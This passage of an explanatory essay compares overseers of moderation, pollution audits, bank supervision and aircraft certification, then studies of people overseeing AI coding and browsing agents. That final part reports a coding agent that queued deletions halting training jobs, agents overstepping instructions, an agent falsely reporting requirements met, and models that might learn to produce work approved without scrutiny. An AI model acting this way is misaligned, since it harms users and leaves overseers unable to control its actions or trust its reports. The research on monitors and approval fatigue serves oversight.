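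The Hebrew results show that cultural closeness isn't enough. Hebrew is more standardized than Arabic and its speakers mostly live in Israel, so BSR thought Hebrew reviewers were very likely to understand the context. But Meta had lost some of those reviewers in the weeks before the crisis, and it had working software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Without that software, a hostile post might never reach a reviewer who would have understood it.

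On peak days, Meta had up to ten times its usual number of cases and too few reviewers in either language. Unlike Waymo during the San Francisco blackout, it could not send each case to whoever was free, because a reviewer who reads only Portuguese can't review cases in Hebrew.

### Consistency and local pressure

Some companies deliberately avoid adapting their rules to local culture. Representatives of American platforms told Elswah and colleagues that a single set of global rules treats users equally and leaves less room for authoritarian governments to demand changes. Moderators also found one rulebook easier to learn.

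TikTok, by contrast, adapts some of its rules to local norms. Moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not. Some moderators often forgot which rules applied where. Local rules can also silence people who disagree with local norms, for example on women's rights or LGBTQ+ issues, and moderators who share an intolerant community's standards may enforce its intolerance.

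This is a serious argument for distance, but global rules are not culturally neutral. Many come from American law and norms. Tamil users complained that platforms did not act on caste harassment, although it resembled kinds of harassment that the rules did cover. Global rules also do not prevent all government influence. One policy lead at an American company said the team considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or under government pressure. Elswah and colleagues leave open whether the global approach limits outside interference.

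JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, offers a compromise by assigning moderators to posts from their own countries and relying mainly on people instead of software. Elswah and colleagues report high user satisfaction, but the platform has only about three million users. It also follows each country's laws, so it gives up some of the protection from governments that companies say global rules provide.

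A company may also move its moderators because of concern about their politics. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would move its trust and safety and content moderation teams out of California and base its American content review in Texas. His stated reason was that people would worry less about bias in teams based there.

The move would put reviewers in a different political environment, where Meta might also hire different people, but they would remain in American culture and work for the same employer. Whether that makes decisions fairer is separate from whether it makes people trust them more. Meta could test fairness by giving reviewers in both states the same posts without saying who wrote them, and comparing their decisions with those of a politically mixed panel. If the two groups made the same mistakes, the reviewers' location would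 matter only for trust.

### Do blurred or grey images help?

Distance might also protect moderators from distress, though outsiders suffer too. The experts in Chicago recognized dead people from their own community in a drawing where a stranger would have seen only faces. Many of the moderators whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed described trauma from the material, and some could take a break to recover only if they had not used up their daily hour of breaks.

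Facebook lets moderators put some distance between themselves and an image by blurring it or removing the color. Blurring may also make moderators behave less morally, since people acted more selfishly in the laboratory experiments with blurred faces. The experiments on moderation measured how moderators felt and, in some cases, how accurately they worked, but they did not test for this effect.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran, 2019) describes the most realistic experiment, which took place in live review work at Google. Moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, then altered ones for two weeks. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive feelings afterward and still flagged the most violent images effectively. The 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer positive feelings and found the blur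 frustrating. Neither change reduced negative feelings. Everybody saw the ordinary images first, so the improvement with greyscale could partly reflect an expectation that it would help.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, randomly assigned online workers to judge images with different kinds of blur. Blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and about 27 at high strength. When workers could clear a small area of a strongly blurred image by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate as people who saw ordinary images, and about as fast. Among these workers, 18% said such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw ordinary images. But each worker judged just nine images, three of which were harmless, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through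 months of full-time work.

Two newer experiments cast doubt on simpler tools. Lewitzka, Takarangi and colleagues (2026) had 309 people act as moderators and randomly gave them ordinary, blurred or greyscale versions of the same 32 images, most of them disturbing. Neither alteration clearly changed people's mood, their anxiety or how often they involuntarily remembered the images. In the second experiment, 365 people chose which version to see. Those who chose blur or greyscale fared no better, although many believed it had helped.

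Only 14% chose blur and 16% chose greyscale. About half of those who preferred the ordinary images said that they wanted to judge accurately. But accuracy hardly differed. In the first experiment, people correctly identified an average of 13.6 of 14 clear violations in ordinary images, 13.5 in blurred ones and 13.4 in greyscale. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had picked violations that nearly everyone recognized and had excluded participants who missed more than three. The results therefore provide little evidence about accuracy on borderline posts.

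The strength of the blur probably explains some of the conflict between these results. Lewitzka and Takarangi used a blur light enough for participants to make out what was happening, and participants said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. The earlier experiment used a stronger blur, and accuracy fell. A blur light enough for moderators to do their job may not protect them. Letting them uncover only the part they need looks more promising, but the evidence comes from short sessions with people who were not professional moderators.

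### When a moderator sees that the rule is wrong

Some outsourced moderators come from the community they judge but still can't prevent mistakes. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they worked from policies the company had translated from English into Spanish. Harmful posts in Quechua sometimes stayed up because the insult had no Spanish equivalent, so moderators who correctly recognized the harm could not point to a clear violation of the rules.

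These moderators had little power to change the rules, even when they were the only experts on the language. Many of the people who wrote policy for a region had no expertise in its languages. Contracts also discouraged moderators from speaking publicly about the work, so they could not easily complain elsewhere.

Accuracy targets can hide this kind of failure when a company counts every decision that follows the rulebook as correct. If the rulebook allows a vicious Quechua insult, leaving it up counts as correct and removing it counts as an error. A team could meet its 95% target every month while enforcing a rule that produces the wrong result every time.

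Small organizations have less trouble with this. Some online forums that moderate Tamil content employ native speakers, who can tell the policy team when a rule doesn't fit. This could also work over a video call between continents, if someone at the other end had time to listen and the authority to change the rule. Elswah and colleagues recommend giving outsourced moderators a direct line to the policy teams.

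In at least one case, an outsourced worker had too much power rather than too little. During the May 2021 crisis, a worker at one of Meta's contractors was updating a list of blocked hashtags, using a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The worker added #AlAqsa, which many people were using to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Israeli police had entered the mosque on May 7. Searches for the hashtag then failed to show posts about the mosque, and Meta began looking for the cause on May 11, when someone reported the block.

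Somebody who knew the region would almost certainly have recognized the name, but many people who didn't know the region might have recognized it too if Meta had required a second person to check the list. BSR recommended that Meta's own employees approve additions to the list, and that Meta send more Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. Sissons (2022) reports in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact* that Meta committed to carrying out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. A second check would prevent some mistakes by contractors, but it would not help a contractor who has spotted a mistake in Meta's own rules.

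### Replacing moderators with AI

In 2026, platforms were shifting review work from contracted moderators to AI. This spares people from looking at disturbing material, and software can apply the same rule to millions of posts without tiring or losing track of which country a post comes from. Whether it also reduces cultural distance depends largely on who trained the software on what counts as a violation.

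Contracted moderators label much of the material that companies use to train these systems. BSR thought Meta's Arabic software was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because it had learned from the decisions of reviewers who didn't know the dialect or the culture. Elswah and colleagues found the same weakness in Maghrebi Arabic, where few of the people labeling the data spoke the local dialects. A system that perfectly copied the two Chicago students' labels would have missed about three-quarters of what the local experts considered aggressive.

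When Elswah and colleagues did their research, companies were already using large language models on Quechua posts, which surprised language experts who thought the models weren't ready. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 AI experts about the same four languages, also describes automated moderation as struggling with them. Language models have improved a great deal since then and may now interpret Quechua much better. But even a model that interprets an insult perfectly will leave it up if its instructions don't cover that kind of insult.

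Removing the moderators also removes people who might have objected. This matters little if nobody was listening to them, but a company that wanted to learn where its rules fail would have fewer people to ask.

AI could instead help platforms make better use of the few insiders they have. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which tweets the students and experts would disagree about. After only 50 tweets, it scored about 0.55, compared with a baseline of about 0.25, on a 0-to-1 scale combining how many disagreements a model finds with how many of its predictions are right. A platform could use such a model to send likely disagreements to someone from the community and leave the rest to software or outsiders. However, the Chicago model relied on people to first mark the guns, joints and hand gestures in every image, and a platform whose staff didn't know that gestures mattered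 would not have marked them.

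## When organizational distance protects independence

The local experts in Chicago recognized threats that outsiders missed, and unlike many insiders, they had no reason to keep quiet about them. An auditor whose client can replace them, or an engineer who certifies an employer's product, may understand a problem and still leave it out of the report. This incentive to stay quiet is the other half of the fifth crux, and the best evidence on it comes from factories in western India.

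### Auditors who depend on the factories they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to send the state regulator an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures the pollution from the plant's chimneys and drains. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditors who worked for outside firms and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. But the study found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Given that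 shortfall, some auditors probably invented readings instead of taking them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for four changes, which ran through 2009 and 2010.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
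- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which made plants look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

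| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Far more of the auditors' readings than the engineers' fell just below the limit, so some auditors were still understating their figures.

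About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at control plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would exceed the entire legal limit. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few control plants with extreme readings also account for much of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

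The plants that polluted most had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

### Which part was organizational distance

Both systems required auditors to visit the plants and take samples there, so the new rules did not bring them physically closer. Some auditors probably skipped sampling under the old system, but more likely because of the low fees and weak checks than because of the journey. Expertise can't explain the result either, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. A firm working under both was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules.

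Random assignment and central payment increased organizational distance, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. The rechecks and the accuracy bonus instead added oversight of the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year of the new system, before the bonus began, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. But reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it was introduced, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also found tentative evidence that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them. Some of the benefit may therefore be possible without changing who employs the overseer.

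Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A reputation for leniency remains valuable as long as plants choose their auditors, even if someone rechecks the work. Without rechecks, an auditor can accept a higher fee and keep inventing figures. This argument is plausible, but it comes from economic reasoning rather than the experiment.

Gujarat has since adopted random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has matched auditors with plants since 2015, and the plants again pay for the audits, at a fixed price. A plant that can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has little to offer in exchange for a favorable report. The source of the money therefore probably matters less to an auditor's independence than who can withhold it.

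India's national rules are looser. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that under the Environmental Audit Rules of 2025, either the government or the company behind a project may hire the auditor. The rules forbid other financial ties between the auditor and the company but leave payment to later guidelines. A regulator must also be able to act on honest audits, and 49% of posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025.

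In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An outside firm's name on a report is therefore weak evidence of independence, whether the report covers a company's accounts, a robotaxi service or an AI developer's models.

### When the bank examiner's office closes

In American bank regulation, by contrast, the overseers moved farther away but kept the same employer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks through more than 60 field offices. When it closes one, examiners from a more distant office take over.

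Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that banks took more risks after their regulator's local office closed, paying out more cash, lending more and relying more on borrowed money than similar banks in the same place at the same time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) gives figures from an earlier draft. Capital fell by 3.7% relative to other banks, so a bank's capital would have dropped from 8% of its assets to about 7.7%. Dividends rose by 10% more than at other banks, and failures increased two to three years after the closure.

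Officials in Washington could see these capital ratios in the banks' regular reports, but they presumably lost information that the reports don't capture well, such as how risky the loans were or how competent the managers seemed. In the Boston Fed's *Ensuring 'safety and soundness' amid COVID-19* (2022), an examiner who had to work remotely during the pandemic said "it's not as easy to size people up" and also found it harder to check a suspicion with colleagues.

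The evidence suggests that the OCC wasn't closing offices where banks were already in trouble. It tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business. In the 2017 version of their study, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela also found that opening an office had the opposite effect from closing one, and that closures had no effect on state-chartered banks in the same areas, which the OCC doesn't supervise.

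It is less certain that distance itself was responsible. In that version, the effect on capital did not grow significantly with the extra driving time across all banks together, although it did in one size group. The researchers compared banks under the same office to hold its resources constant, but acknowledged that an office may divide those resources unevenly. An examiner who spends longer on the road may have less time for each bank, which is closer to a problem of span than of distance.

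Examiners who work near a bank might also become too friendly with it. If this danger outweighed the benefits of being nearby, banks should become safer when their examiners move away. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found the opposite in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, which covers small banks under three federal regulators, including the OCC, from 2002 to 2013. After a regulator's local office closed, lending rose by 6–10% and a standard measure of risk worsened by 19–32% of its average. Banks that had lost their local office before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it. Larger increases in distance were also associated with riskier behavior, which is better evidence for an effect of distance than the OCC study provides.

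Nearby examiners may still sometimes go easy on banks, even though the benefit of what they learned was greater on average. Whom examiners answer to also matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) compared federal and state supervisors using a law that makes them take turns examining the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. According to Lim and colleagues, the study attributes this to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy. Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but banks also reported worse assets under federal supervision, which suggests that federal supervisors made them admit to problems.

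Being near the work is therefore different from answering to people with a stake in it, and in banking the two seem to have opposite effects. Proximity helps examiners find problems, but concern for the local economy or a client's goodwill makes them less willing to report what they find. Moving an overseer to a distant office to protect their independence may make problems harder to find without making the overseer more willing to report them.

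### Code reviewers a ten-minute walk apart

Physical distance ought to matter less to a software engineer reviewing a colleague's code than to a bank examiner, because the engineer can see all the code on a screen, while the examiner needs to learn things that aren't in the files. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) tested this in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* at a large online retailer, where other engineers must review important code before it goes live.

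Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments on each program than those whose team was split between two buildings. The gap mostly disappeared when the offices closed and everyone worked from home. Sitting together increased comments by an estimated 18.3%. The change came entirely from teammates, while reviewers from other teams commented about as much as before. The lost comments were disproportionately ones that a model trained on engineers' ratings predicted to be helpful.

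Code quality also seems to have improved when people returned to the office. After the company asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates were based at the same site became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. Such bugs occurred in about 3.5% of programs overall.

The stand-in view doesn't easily explain these results, because the reviewers saw the same code wherever they sat. But the number of kilometers hardly mattered either, since teams split between buildings ten minutes apart exchanged as little feedback as teams spread across several states. Even one teammate in another building reduced comments between people who still sat together, probably because the whole team then held its daily meeting online. Holding that meeting differently might have prevented some of the loss.

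About half of the effect came from follow-up exchanges, partly because engineers asked more questions when their reviewers were nearby. At Emory, staff called more often when the doctor was in Perth and awake. In both cases, people asked for help more often when asking felt easy, and physical distance can make it easier or harder.

Code review is also only partly comparable to inspection. The reviewers who commented more were teammates under the same manager, and Emanuel and colleagues measured how much useful advice they gave, not how often they refused to approve a colleague's work. The company typically adds a second reviewer from outside the team for expertise, and that reviewer may also find it easier to object.

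### Near the plant but not employed by it

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants get the benefits of being close to the work, but they aren't employed by the plant, so the operator can't dismiss them for what they report. They could still become friends with the people they inspect, so the regulator limits how long they stay at a plant and how they socialize.

*Examining from Home* notes that federal examiners often work full-time at the largest banks. In a 2013 report that Lim and colleagues quote, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worried that examiners who stay at one bank for many years may "get stale and become too familiar" with its managers.

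A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn the plant or the bank from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year because they need time to understand a client's books. Gujarat's old system let an audit firm stay for three years and the nuclear regulator allows seven, but this evidence doesn't show which is better.

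The Gujarat audits show that rotation alone doesn't keep overseers independent. Under the old system, auditors had to leave each plant after three years, which can break up friendships, but they still misreported pollution because their next customer would also be looking for a lenient auditor. For the nuclear inspectors, having a separate employer is therefore probably a more important protection than the limit on their stay.

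### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some employees of aircraft manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees check parts of a design against safety rules, and they have also issued certificates that each new airplane needs before it can fly. They know the aircraft better than most government engineers could, and the FAA would need many more staff to replace them, but Boeing pays their salaries.

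Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and drew attention to this arrangement. Both kinds of failure contributed. Boeing's employees were too close to the company to be fully independent, and the FAA's staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that pushed the planes' noses down. Taking all the work away from Boeing's employees would have addressed only the first problem.

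Congress kept the system but passed a law in 2020 that prohibits managers from interfering with the employees' certification work and gives the FAA a say in who does it. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under that law reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit to protect its members, but that the company could still retaliate against them through pay or furlough order. This is the same weakness as in Gujarat, where the auditors had formal protections but the plants controlled their income.

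The FAA also took back some of the work when it stopped letting Boeing issue certificates for new 737 MAX airplanes in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. Like the rotation of federal and state bank supervisors, this alternation allows a comparison of the two groups' inspections. If FAA inspectors regularly found more defects in their weeks than Boeing's employees found in theirs, on similar airplanes from the same production lines, that would suggest Boeing's employees were missing problems or letting them pass. Unannounced rechecks of a random sample, as in Gujarat, could then help show which.

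## How people oversee AI agents they work beside

An AI agent's closest possible overseer is the user who gave it the task and is working with it in the same session. They work on the same files, the user doesn't rely on a video link that could degrade the view, and the user can stop the agent within seconds. If distance were the main cause of poor oversight, these users should oversee agents best.

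The user may still be far from where the agent's actions take effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which the company's coding agent queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked the deletions. The user also has a reason to approve the agent's work because they want the task finished, a little like the Boeing employees who certify their own company's aircraft.

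### What the user sees

Agents usually show their users a plan, a record of each action, requests for approval and the finished output. A plan is quick to read but covers only what the agent intends to do. The record of actions is more complete, but often too long to read. An approval request lets the user stop an action before it does damage, but it shows only that step. The output is easy to check only if the user knows what a correct result looks like.

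For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they use AI coding agents. The developers put in most of their effort before and after the agent worked. They listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it, and reviewed the code it produced. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

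Developers found AI-written code harder to review than they expected. One wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent quite a while working out how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such developers as "cognitively distant" from the code, which is the out-of-the-loop problem occurring without any physical distance.

The developers coped by taking four shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming it had followed the plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. And they trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when the agents agreed, although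 both agents can miss the same thing, as the two students labeling tweets from Chicago did.

Nobody can read everything an agent produces, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts developers take as necessary adaptations. Whether these shortcuts are safe depends on how often errors occur in the parts people skip, which interviews can't measure. Also, 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

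### Code that looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well programmers oversee a coding agent by planting errors in its work. They gave 36 programmers the agent and six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. An automatic check rejected the visible failure, with a comment explaining what was wrong, but passed the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

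In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they almost had to, because they could not submit a task until the check passed. They found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. This rate differed greatly between tasks, yet participants were about equally confident across tasks that their solution met all the requirements.

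| Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept the first waitlist request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
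| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants missed a defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. A manager would have learned very little by asking these programmers whether they were sure. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have worked somewhat better, since participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But these ratings would only have helped the manager compare the same person's tasks, because one person's 4 could involve less checking than another person's 3.

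Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one. But in 23 of those cases, the extra checks were generic and found nothing, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. People can take part in the work without evaluating it. A regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's side was mostly "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

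The two are hard to tell apart by how busy someone looks. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. They also took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they aimed the checks better. One participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Most people who work with agents don't get a list of the mistakes they approved, so the improvement may be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory.

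A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only a hint. If it holds up, even one success may be enough to cause the automation conundrum.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

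The tasks were short and nothing depended on them. One participant said they checked less than they would have for serious work. But programmers at work have far more code to review, and nobody has warned them that the checks are incomplete.

### Clearer records of what the agent did

Advocates of the stand-in view would blame the display. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tried to improve the display for Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

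The first study used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps beside screenshots of what it did. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed the estimate, but none of the three found the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, though the cart in the browser contained two.

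Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows the process clearly but not how well the agent carried out each step, so it encourages people to take the same shortcut as the developers who trusted plans.

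The third study combined the checklist with the full record and compared this with the existing display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one.

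They did catch errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Each of these averages covers only 11 judgments, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger. The checklist's green check marks may have caused the higher confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. A checklist based on independent evidence might do better, if it were practical to produce.

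### Approving less and interrupting more

Laboratory studies don't show what people do after months with an agent, but Anthropic can observe this in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stop.

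Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which would be a sensible way to save their attention for when it is needed.

The same figures could also reflect worse oversight, if new users were catching problems when asked for approval. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 turns go wrong. A new user who refuses ten bad actions when asked for approval and interrupts another five stops 15 of the 20. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts nine stops only nine. But if the new user was clicking "approve" without reading, they stopped only the five they interrupted, and the experienced user did better.

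The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had already had enough help (7%). Users who reach 750 sessions are unlikely to be typical of those who start, so some of the change with experience may reflect which users stay.

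People were less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But like Waymo's cars, it can ask only about the problems it detects.

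### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's August 2026 figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this fatigue, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently can say no when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on.

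Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes much closer to measuring fatigue. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check by an AI model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

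Testers blocked six of the commands that the automated check let through. For this kind of decision, adding a human approver in the session would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default for many customers in August. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who read the least from the start. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious.

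Without the automated check, users often wouldn't review each action carefully. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%, usually because it misjudged whether the user had agreed to that particular action. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. When it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, approvals go back to the user, who may be out of practice after hours without reviewing any.

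### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage goes beyond one tiring session. An agent produces more than anyone can review, so its user takes shortcuts and approves work routinely. Because the agent does the work, the user practices less and gradually loses the skill needed to spot its mistakes. If developers treat the user's approvals as a sign of quality and train new models on them, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed work that people approve even more readily.

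Each step is plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other kinds of automation.

| Claim | Evidence from people overseeing agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading approval requests | Anthropic's usage data and its later experiment | A 2013 study of boredom in people supervising several drones |
| People rely on shortcuts | Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews | Decades of research on over-trust in automation |
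| Skills fade with long use | None that followed users over time | Studies of colonoscopy and essay writing, and automation research since 1983 |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | None | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

An experiment that Mitchell and colleagues don't cite makes the case for short-term fatigue fairly strong. The case for lasting loss of skill still rests on a reasonable analogy between a programmer who stops writing code and a pilot who stops flying by hand. But in the experiment with silent defects, people who often delegated work to agents caught about as many defects as people who seldom did. This is weak evidence against rapid decline, since frequent users may have started out more skilled. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a potential one.

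The paper proposes six groups of remedies. The first adds deliberate friction, such as having users write down their own judgment before they see the agent's. The second saves attention by requesting fewer approvals and grouping related actions into one review. The third monitors the overseers, for instance by planting known errors to see who catches them, though the paper acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance. The other three are training, including regular work without AI; breaks and rotation; and roles in which the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work.

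Reducing the number of approval requests has the best support so far, because the testers' performance fell sharply as requests accumulated. The Gujarat audits support separating the reviewer from the person who wants a favorable result, although factories had far more to hide than most programmers do. Monitoring would have to track something other than keystrokes, because counting them would penalize people who stop to think. Mitchell and colleagues call for others to design and test measures like these with agents, and until someone does, most of the list is informed guesswork.

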